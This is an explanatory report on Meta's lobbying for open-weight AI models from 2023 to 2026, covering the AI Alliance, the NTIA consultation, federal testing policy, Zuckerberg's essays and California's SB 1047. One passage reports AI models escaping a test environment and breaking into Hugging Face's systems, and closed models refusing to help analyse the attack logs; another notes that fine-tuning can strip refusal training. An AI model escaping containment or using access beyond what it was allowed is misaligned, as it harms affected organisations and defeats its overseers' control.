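# Meta's policy advocacy for open-weight AI models, 2023 to 2026

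## Open weights, Meta's interest in them, and the coalitions it joined

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, publishes some of its AI models for anyone to download. Since 2023 it has campaigned in Washington, D.C., California and the European Union against laws that would restrict this. The dispute concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and change it.

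An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download and customise. Most leading American developers keep their best models closed, so users of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT send text to the developer's servers and get an answer back. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have come to dominate the open-weight market, with Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM in the lead.

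### What publication allows, and why nobody can undo it

People usually change a downloaded model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples at a small fraction of the original training cost. A hospital can fine-tune a model on its own records without sending them to anyone. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says open models matter for professional uses including sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing. But fine-tuning can also teach a model harmful skills, or undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

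After launching a closed model, its developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, repair a fault or withdraw the model. A developer cannot do any of this to copies of a model stored on other people's computers. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it does not stop people who are willing to ignore it. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about two weeks someone had posted the weights on a public forum, and copies are still in circulation.

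Permanence also attracts businesses, which can build on downloaded weights without worrying that the supplier will raise the price or retire the model. The policy argument is therefore usually about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology and closed models. Publishing the weights adds little risk if a closed model or a search engine will give the same dangerous help, but otherwise it may permanently add a lot.

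Meta calls its releases "open source", and many people object. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, requires that a licence not discriminate against any person or field of use. In October 2024 it published a separate definition for AI, which requires a developer to release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data themselves may stay private. Llama's licence alone disqualifies it, because it bars some uses and requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The Initiative had already rejected the label for Llama 2 in July 2023 because of such restrictions, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'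 He's Pushing*. The distinction matters legally wherever a law exempts "open source" models.

Lawmakers also need a way to say which models are powerful enough to regulate, and several have chosen training compute: the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that went into training. A common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in use for each token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of six is two operations per weight to process a token and about four more to work out how each weight should change. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives roughly $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

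A regulator can calculate this number before anyone has tested the model, which is its main advantage. But it is only a rough guide to ability, because a developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger, stronger one. The small model then gains some of the ability that the larger model needed more compute to acquire.

### Meta's commercial interest

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out the business case for open weights in July 2024 in an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published alongside Llama 3.1. The essay discusses safety and the public interest at length. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the essay's claim that openness will keep power from concentrating in a few companies. The essay's commercial reasoning is more specific and unusually frank for a policy document.

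Zuckerberg's case for open weights drew on Meta's experience with Apple. Meta's apps reach many of their users through Apple's phones, and he complained about Apple's fees, its rules and the features it had blocked. He did not want to build the next generation of products on a competitor's closed AI, and releasing Llama was a way to prevent that. If enough outside developers adopted Llama, they would write tools for it, chipmakers would tune their hardware to it, and Meta would benefit from a standard that no rival controlled. He argued that this would work only if the models stayed open "generation after generation".

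Giving the model away also cost Meta less than it would have cost a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money by selling access to their models, but Meta makes its money from advertising. Releasing Llama therefore "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research", Zuckerberg wrote. He added that competition was so close that releasing any one model gave away little advantage.

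This makes Meta's lobbying easy to understand, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong, since a company can profit from a policy that is also good for the public. Still, Meta's support for openness depends on business facts that can change, and one changed in 2026, when Meta opened a paid interface to its models, the Meta Model API, with Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a price far below that of near rivals, which charged $25 to $50 per million tokens of output. The article notes that Meta, like Google, can subsidise such prices from advertising. Meta therefore still doesn't depend on selling access, but it now has sales that an open release could undercut.

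### From Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta's practice was never as firm as the essay's language. In 2024 Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make a model unsafe to release. On 30 July 2025 he published a letter on "personal superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that serves an individual's goals. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan read this as a sign that Meta might scale back its releases.

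On 8 April 2026, Meta unveiled a closed model, Muse Spark. It was Meta's first model since hiring Alexandr Wang to lead its AI work (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model small enough to run on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics chip. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence. This standard open-source licence lacks Llama's restrictions on use. Nolan (2026) noted in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, so the larger model's weights stayed private. Zuckerberg published a long essay on American open-source AI the same day, and Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model.

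Before keeping that promise, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September through its paid interface and its coding product, Muse Code. That day, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 and had not decided about 1.3. On 12 October, Meta released the Muse Wonder series, again through the paid interface and Muse Code. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the series as the company's most capable models.

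Three days later Meta published the weights of 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the two are the same model. It has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that it runs on two linked Apple desktop computers. As of early December 2026 there is no public sign of a decision on 1.3.

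Meta's licence terms became more restrictive between August and October. Muse Spark Open comes under Meta's own Muse Model License, with "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use it free of charge. This wording implies that some developers may not, and the Open Source Initiative rejects that kind of restriction. Meta therefore has a small model under a true open-source licence and a large one under restricted terms, and it keeps its best models closed.

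Meta may be acting for safety reasons, as the 2025 letter said it would. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and says the model met the release thresholds in its internal risk framework. Or Meta may be acting commercially, giving away models that no longer earn much and selling the rest. The timing fits the commercial explanation well, since two newer releases had overtaken 1.2 by the time its weights came out. But a cautious developer might also wait a few months before taking an irreversible step, so the timing is not conclusive. Under either explanation, "generation after generation" no longer describes Meta's releases.

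### The AI Alliance

Meta's first large coalition was the AI Alliance, which it launched with IBM on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. The companies included AMD, Intel, Oracle, Sony, Dell, Stability AI and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. Most of the others were public or academic bodies, such as NASA, the US National Science Foundation, the physics laboratory CERN, and more than a dozen universities, including Yale, Berkeley, Tokyo and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

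The AI Alliance's launch statement listed six objectives, most of them technical or educational. Members would build benchmarks and a catalogue of vetted safety tools, support open models for many languages and for science, and help software run on a wider range of AI chips. They would also train people and hold events. The fifth objective addressed policy through educational material for the public and policymakers on the benefits and risks of AI and on "precision regulation". That phrase usually means regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach that suits a company that publishes models for others to use.

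Governance was unfinished at launch. The statement promised member-run working groups, a governing board and a technical oversight committee. Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research lab, told Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, that the details were still open and might lead to a separate non-profit. Members would start projects on their own, and others could join as they saw fit. One early product was SemiKong, a language model for the semiconductor industry that the member company Aitomatic and its partners built on Llama 3 and released in 2024. It is a small example of Zuckerberg's commercial argument, since outside engineers extended Meta's model at their own expense.

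The founding members did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia. Weiss said the group appeared to be an attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Gil complained that the past year's conversation about AI had centred on very few institutions. When asked which ones, he named none but implied that the answer was obvious.

Critics focused on the word "open". Sriram Raghavan, an IBM vice-president, told Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, that the Alliance had not yet defined the word and would set up a working group to do so, perhaps with several levels of openness. Lazzaro was suspicious, with some reason. That summer, researchers had called Meta's open-source claim for Llama 2 "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", and Meta was now helping to lead a group that planned to define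 the term. To her, Meta seemed to be changing the ideals instead of meeting them, and she asked whether the effort would favour companies that were already large. She also granted that the universities and science agencies gave the group some balance.

A graded scale of openness is reasonable, because weights, code, data and licence can each be open or closed, and a single yes or no hides those differences. But a vague term helps anyone who wants an exemption from a law. The Alliance's broad membership was useful in the same way. When the Alliance sent comments to the US government and took a position on California's SB 1047, it spoke as a coalition that included famous universities, though its launch statement did not commit them to any position on publishing the most powerful models.

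By 2026 the Alliance was no longer the main group advocating for open weights. When the industry organised to defend them that summer, Meta and IBM signed on under their own names, and the Alliance was not among the signatories.

### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), it triggered the industry's response. PPC Land, a marketing news site, wrote that parts of the Trump administration were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. Twenty-five organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July.

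Accounts differ on who organised the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) credits Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, while the software developer Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft shepherded it. Both companies host a copy. Either way, a company that had stayed out of the AI Alliance was now in the lead, and Meta was one of 25 signatories. Only six of them came from the Alliance's founding list: Dell, Hugging Face, IBM, the Linux Foundation, Meta and ServiceNow. The others included the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the French developer Mistral, Mozilla and Palantir, but no universities or science agencies.

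The signatories ask Washington for more access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and, most importantly, no "premature restrictions on open models". The text never mentions China, but the last request would also apply to a ban on Kimi K3, since it is an open model.

The signatories' arguments about access, competition and customer control resemble those in Zuckerberg's 2024 essay. Their passage on risk is more candid than most industry lobbying. They accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength that they can inspect and adapt.

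Earlier that month, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, closed commercial models refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open weights, but weaker evidence that releasing ever stronger weights makes everyone safer, because attackers can download them too.

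The letter also covers distillation, which the signatories call a widely used technique. They warn lawmakers not to confuse it with misappropriation, and want "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" addressed through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" rather than sweeping restrictions. Willison thought this was the only surprising part of the letter. US officials had been accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. Nobody disputes that a developer may distil its own model, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. The disagreement is over training on a competitor's outputs against its terms of service, and the signatories do not specify when that becomes unlawful.

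Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the first weekend, 77 organisations had signed by 27 July, and Willison counted 235 on 2 August. A later copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also lists Amazon, AMD and Intel. Axios suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position, since a chipmaker like Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips. That explanation fits Nvidia well and Meta reasonably well, but it fits OpenAI and Google poorly, since they sell access to closed models. Perhaps they signed because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything. When Meta signed, it had not yet released an open model in its Muse series.

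Anthropic was the only leading American lab to stay out. After accusations that the company wanted a ban to protect its business, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that it had not advocated a ban on open weights as a category. He said it wanted the government to keep powerful chips out of authoritarian hands, stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also disputed the claim that openness favours defenders. He worried that a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to put in place even in the best case. He wanted rigorous testing before release to assess such risks.

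Neither side asks for a ban, so the disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggested. It concerns distillation and when the state may step in. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Anthropic wants tests before release. The difference is moderate for closed models, which the developer can still fix or withdraw after a harm is demonstrated, but large for open weights, because copies will already have spread by then. That is a strong point for Anthropic, and it is also why a testing rule that treats both kinds of model alike on paper would burden Meta more than Anthropic. Mishcon de Reya, in a commentary on Amodei's proposals, found his concerns about cyberattacks credible but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. The firm would regulate by capability and risk, not by openness alone.

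## Meta's case to the US government and the NTIA's decision

Federal officials had considered restricting open weights well before the summer of 2026. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on powerful models with "widely available" weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, handled the work. It published its questions in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024 and gave the public a month to answer.

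The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as general models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to do such things, and built-in safeguards did not exempt it. NTIA invited ideas for voluntary and mandatory rules. It could not impose any, but it could advise the president to restrict publication, and that advice might have led to export controls or a bill in Congress.

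### Meta's argument, premise by premise

Meta replied with a 48-page submission in March 2024, when Llama 2 was its newest language model. The company argued that restrictions would greatly harm the United States and do little to improve safety.

Meta argued in part that closed weights can leak. It pointed to past leaks, to attacks that reconstruct a model from its answers, and to the arrest that month of a Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets. It wrote that closed models create "an illusion of security". The weights of Meta's own first Llama had leaked. But publishing weights guarantees that others can get them, whereas closed weights may never leak, and a thief may keep stolen weights private. The Google case is weak support because it concerned chips and data-centre software, not model weights. Elsewhere in the submission, Meta described limiting staff access to its unreleased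 frontier weights and guarding them as "core intellectual property", which suggests it thought secrecy could work.

Meta also expected open models to match closed ones and then exceed them, whatever the government did. It cited Llama 2, which beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on many benchmarks. But GPT-3 came out in 2020, three years before Llama 2, and OpenAI had since released the much stronger GPT-4. When NTIA asked how long open models usually take to catch up, Meta said it was impossible to give a general estimate. The forecast has held up fairly well. By July 2026, Kimi K3 was close to the best American systems, though no open model has overtaken them. Even a short delay is useful, however, because if a closed model shows a dangerous ability a year before open models acquire it, defenders have a year to prepare. Whether open models catch up also depends partly on what companies like Meta choose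 to publish, so Meta was in effect citing its own plans as a reason not to restrict them.

Meta based its safety case for openness on software, where more people can inspect an open program and so find more flaws. It credited the open-source community with finding and fixing the Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown security flaws. Spectre and Meltdown are odd choices, because they were flaws in proprietary processors. Meta's examples from its own experience were more relevant. Developers sent it dozens of bug reports and requests after the release of Llama 2. Researchers tricked its chatbot BlenderBot 2 into remembering false information, which helped Meta make BlenderBot 3 more resistant to such manipulation.

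In both cases the next model improved, but the published one stayed as it was. Meta conceded that an open model's developer "can't issue patches (unlike for traditional software)". When NTIA asked whether anyone could regain control of weights after publication, Meta knew of no technique that a determined and well-resourced actor could not overcome. A flaw in published weights is therefore permanent, and anyone who describes it informs attackers as well as defenders. Meta's answer was to test models before release and offer tools such as Llama Guard, which filters a model's inputs and outputs. A hospital will install such a filter, but someone who wants harmful answers will not. Outside scrutiny is a good argument that openness helps research, but a much weaker argument that it makes the released model safer.

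Meta relied on the method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had published a month earlier. The paper sets out six steps for measuring marginal risk: identify the threat, estimate the existing risk without open models, list the existing defences, look for evidence that open models add risk, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions. Most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. But Kapoor and colleagues did think open image models had added real risk in one area, the production of sexual images of children and of people who had not consented.

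Meta chose phishing emails as its worked example. Criminals sent them long before language models existed, and the harm occurs only when somebody opens an attachment or gives away a password. The best defences are therefore at the receiving end, and language models can help detect the emails. The argument is reasonable, but phishing is an easy case. Meta did not apply the method to biological weapons, although it said it had hired outside experts to help test for chemical and biological risks. Its use of the method also depended on the earlier premises that closed weights will leak and that open models will catch up anyway, which make almost any release look harmless by comparison.

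When NTIA asked which risks of open weights were the most severe, Meta answered that restricting them would let other countries take the lead. It cited strong models from Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba in China and from the United Arab Emirates, and said that US export controls on encryption in early web browsers had backfired. Tencent's and Baidu's models were closed at the time, so they were evidence that China could build good models but not that it would release the weights. Meta was right about the danger but probably wrong about its main cause. Chinese companies later released open weights and overtook American companies without any US ban on open weights to help them, and Meta itself was turning towards closed models for part of that time.

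American open-weight models can also help the countries Meta was worried about. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta said this broke its terms, but it had no practical way to enforce them.

### What Meta asked for

Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Meta rejected training compute as a long-term measure of risk, because costs were falling and a small fine-tuned model might be as dangerous as a large one. The criticism is fair, but it could justify regulating more models as easily as fewer. The obvious alternative is to test what a model can do, but Meta thought it "premature to require specific measurements and benchmarks" until experts agreed on them.

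Meta wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop those common tests. The company asked for proper funding for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST to evaluate models. It also asked for bipartisan federal legislation so that each state would not write its own rules. It did not want binding law yet. It contrasted the US government's patience with the approach of the European Union, which it accused of regulating AI before understanding it. Meta also asked the US government to resist foreign governments' demands for access to American models.

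Under this programme, no binding rules would apply to a release until the standards were ready, so it would offer no protection against a dangerous model that arrived before then. The approach is sensible if no such model arrives in that period.

Meta told the government that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced" and gave examples of models it had held back, including Audiobox, which could imitate voices, and a system that reconstructs images from brain activity. It added that publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all", because training costs might soon exceed $1 billion. Its closed Muse models of 2026 therefore didn't contradict its earlier position.

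### Other submissions

OpenAI saw more risk in open weights. It told the government that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign states who were using ChatGPT, and that it could do so partly because its model was closed. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that followed the consultation, points out that the hackers had chosen a closed model even though open ones were available. That weakens the idea that attackers need open weights, but the evidence may be skewed because a developer cannot see hackers who run a model on their own machines.

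The AI Alliance sent a comment in favour of openness. In its own submission, Meta listed the Alliance among the bodies whose work the government should build on instead of passing binding laws, and disclosed that it had co-founded the group. A more independent group of supporters, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, Mozilla and dozens of other organisations and academics, wrote to the commerce secretary in March 2024. They said that open models help competition, research and civil rights, and that any restriction should rest on clear evidence of marginal risk. Some of these organisations often oppose Meta on other issues, so their support is better evidence than the Alliance's that the argument for openness does not depend on Meta's interests.

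### The July 2024 report

NTIA received 332 comments and published its report on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. The agency based its assessment on marginal risk but defined the term more narrowly than Meta had. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed weights, if it exceeded the risk from smaller models and from other technology such as search engines, and if future releases would increase it beyond what existing open models already allowed.

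The last condition follows from the fact that nobody can withdraw published weights, so a rule can only affect new ones. But it has an awkward consequence when a regulator applies it to one release after another. If $R_k$ is the total risk after the $k$-th release, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(R_k - R_{k-1}) = R_n - R_0$$

Each model release may add too little risk to justify a restriction, even as the total risk becomes large. NTIA recognized part of this problem, warning that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe.

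On biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help than information already on the internet. It noted that a weapon-maker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It was unsure about cyberattacks, but thought open weights might help attackers most in the near term with phishing and similar deception. Meta had used this same risk as an example of one that open models did not increase. The evidence of harm was strongest for sexual images. People were already using open models to make child abuse material and fake nude pictures of real people, and needed only a set of images to fine-tune a model to do this.

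The NTIA agreed with Meta that American open models could spread American standards abroad and that outside researchers learn a lot from having the weights. But it saw a conflict, which Meta had not addressed, between open models and export controls on chips. The controls are meant to stop rival countries from training powerful models, and a country that can download one from an American company needs fewer chips.

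NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled out a future need for them. An NTIA fact sheet (2024) advised the government not to restrict systems that were already available. This was a nearly complete victory for Meta on the immediate question of whether to impose restrictions. The Open Technology Institute welcomed the approach in New America's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance* (2024), and Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group, stressed the lack of evidence for restrictions.

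NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the dangerous model. Its *Recommendations* tried to solve this with a plan to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. For each risk, officials would choose early warning signs, set a threshold for each sign, and prepare possible responses. Closed models would give the best warnings because open models usually acquire the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to keep measuring it.

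If a risk crossed its threshold and clearly outweighed the benefits, the government's responses could include requiring a licence before release, limiting access to approved researchers, or banning publication of the weights while still letting the developer offer the model through its own servers. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models the government or outside auditors should test before their weights became public. It partly agreed with Meta about compute, saying that a compute threshold could help identify models for closer study but would go out of date. Its example was Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several benchmarks. The plan answered Meta's argument about missing evidence better than a ban would have, but it depended on monitoring that NTIA said the government lacked the capacity to do.

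### Federal policy after January 2025

In its final week, the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of some very powerful closed models but exempted published weights. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, and his administration dropped the export rule in May. The plan to monitor open models appears to have lapsed with the order that commissioned it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in July the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models and left decisions about release to developers. The renamed centre still did some testing, though for a different purpose, and reported in September 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance and security.

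According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites US media, Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed the leading developers a framework for these tests. People familiar with it said that developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. The framework left out American open-weight models, though one that made a large advance might have to be tested later.

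Testing closed models first fits NTIA's idea of an early warning. But NTIA had also wanted some powerful models tested before developers released their weights, because nobody can reverse such a release. The exemption is defensible while American open models are weaker than closed ones, but it becomes harder to defend as the gap shrinks, because officials would then have to notice an advance before the developer released the model.

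Despite the exemption, the White House left open weights off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. Pressure for restrictions came mostly from concern about China. After American companies accused Chinese developers of copying their models by distillation, people in the industry feared that Washington would put those developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. It had not done so by mid-October, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Washington was relying on narrower measures, including limits on government purchases and support for American competitors, while companies such as Anthropic added technical barriers to distillation.

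A general ban would also be hard to enforce. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints. Chips are one candidate, and in November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the United States has no general federal ban on publishing open weights or on using Chinese ones.

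### Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026

Six days after the White House presented its testing framework, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He repeated two arguments from 2024, that open systems become more secure because more people can inspect and strengthen them, and that American models should spread widely so that they would carry American values. He now cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example for the security argument. But his main argument was about the balance of power, and he did not mention marginal risk or NIST.

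He asked readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win unfairly, but if everyone had one, the courts would work better than they do today. Similarly, he argued, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, they would use them to secure their systems. He concluded that the greatest danger was concentration. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk others were discussing.

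The argument works best where attack and defence need similar tools and move at similar speeds. Zuckerberg added that defenders such as governments would have more computing power, a point he had also made in July 2024. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told TIME at the time that not all large actors are benevolent, and that authoritarian states would use models like Llama to strengthen their hold on power. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, raised the separate problem of control, which distributing a system widely does not solve. After recent incidents in which AI models had hacked companies, he asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter.

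Biology is the hardest case for the essay. Zuckerberg noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so on a large scale. He proposed controlling physical materials, speeding up the approval of treatments, and changing strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". But Meta had told NTIA in 2024 that it could not patch or recover released weights, so the change of strategy would come too late for an open model. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, similarly objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle an engineered pandemic or another harm that society cannot fix by trial and error.

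The essay goes further on China than the 2024 submission, in which Meta had warned that foreign models would fill the gap if Washington restricted American ones. Zuckerberg now opposed limits on foreign open models too, arguing that such limits would give Americans worse AI and centralise control. He preferred to help American developers compete by loosening rules on training data and protecting distillation, on the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe". The Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models. Those companies could use Zuckerberg's principle to defend the practice, so it fits poorly with his wish to slow foreign rivals.

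He wanted to keep export controls on chips as his main tool for slowing them. Meta had criticised export controls on encryption in 2024, so it now favours controls on hardware but opposes them on software and weights. The distinction is reasonable, since a government can stop a shipment of chips more easily than a download. But NTIA's objection still applies, because every strong model that Meta gives away reduces the number of chips a rival needs.

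The proposals also suit Meta's business. Platformer argues that chip controls hold back Meta's Chinese competitors, that looser data rules would help Meta in copyright lawsuits, and that a right to distil would let it learn from the leading labs. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick agrees with Zuckerberg on open models and distillation but distrusts him because Meta did so much to centralise social media. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Zuckerberg was right about open-source AI, but that a world in which everyone used Meta's open models would benefit only Meta.

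Zuckerberg offered more cooperation on government testing than Meta had in 2024, with less delay. He proposed that leading labs give the government unfinished versions of new models, called checkpoints, and lend it engineers to help secure critical systems before public release. He opposed a fixed review period for every model and wrote that even a month's delay "could add significant risk to American leadership", though he accepted that a longer wait might be right in some cases. Early access would give officials more time to prepare, but developers often add abilities late in training, so a checkpoint may lack some of the final model's abilities. The proposal also gives the government no power to stop a release, a power that matters most for open-weight models.

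Zuckerberg assigned that decision to Meta's board instead. Its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This commitment is more specific than anything in the 2024 submission, which described internal reviews and case-by-case decisions. The check is limited, however, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's voting shares and can replace the directors.

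## Meta's opposition to California's SB 1047

In the spring of 2024, while NTIA was still working on its report, California's legislature was moving towards the kind of binding law that Meta had told the federal government it did not want yet. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, on 7 February. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists ten amended versions between March and August, and these frequent changes made the debate hard to follow. By July some critics were attacking provisions Wiener had already removed, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

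### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models whose training used more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but only the legislature could change the dollar figure, apart from adjustments for inflation. The version the Senate passed in May had no cost condition. It also covered any model likely to perform as well as one that used $10^{26}$ operations in 2024, so it would have covered more models each year as training methods improved.

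Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model and how those tests accounted for later modifications by others. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The bill also required yearly outside audits starting in 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and it protected whistleblowers.

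SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or at least $500 million of damage from such a cyberattack. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

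That exclusion is a narrow form of the marginal-risk test that Meta had recommended to NTIA. The 5 June version of the bill had a broader one, which counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". An Assembly committee narrowed it, which moved the bill away from Meta's position on this point. The committee was concerned that the broader wording might not cover a robot that stabbed people, because its maker could have used a knife instead.

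Only the state attorney general could sue under the bill's safety rules. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation, and it applied only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages, or ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

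### Meta's letter of June 2024

Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy, set out the company's objections in a five-page letter to Wiener. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* calls it Meta's first public attack on state-level AI regulation. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) dates the letter to June. The bill's text changed twice that month, on the 5th and the 20th. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, marks the changes between versions.

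Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of safe development, but he accused the senator of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He said that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill called for, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. This fairly described the 5 June version, which required developers to implement all relevant guidance from NIST and from the Frontier Model Division, a state office that did not yet exist. The 20 June version only required developers to consider such guidance, but it still called for tests that would give "reasonable assurance" of safety, and nobody knew which tests would be enough.

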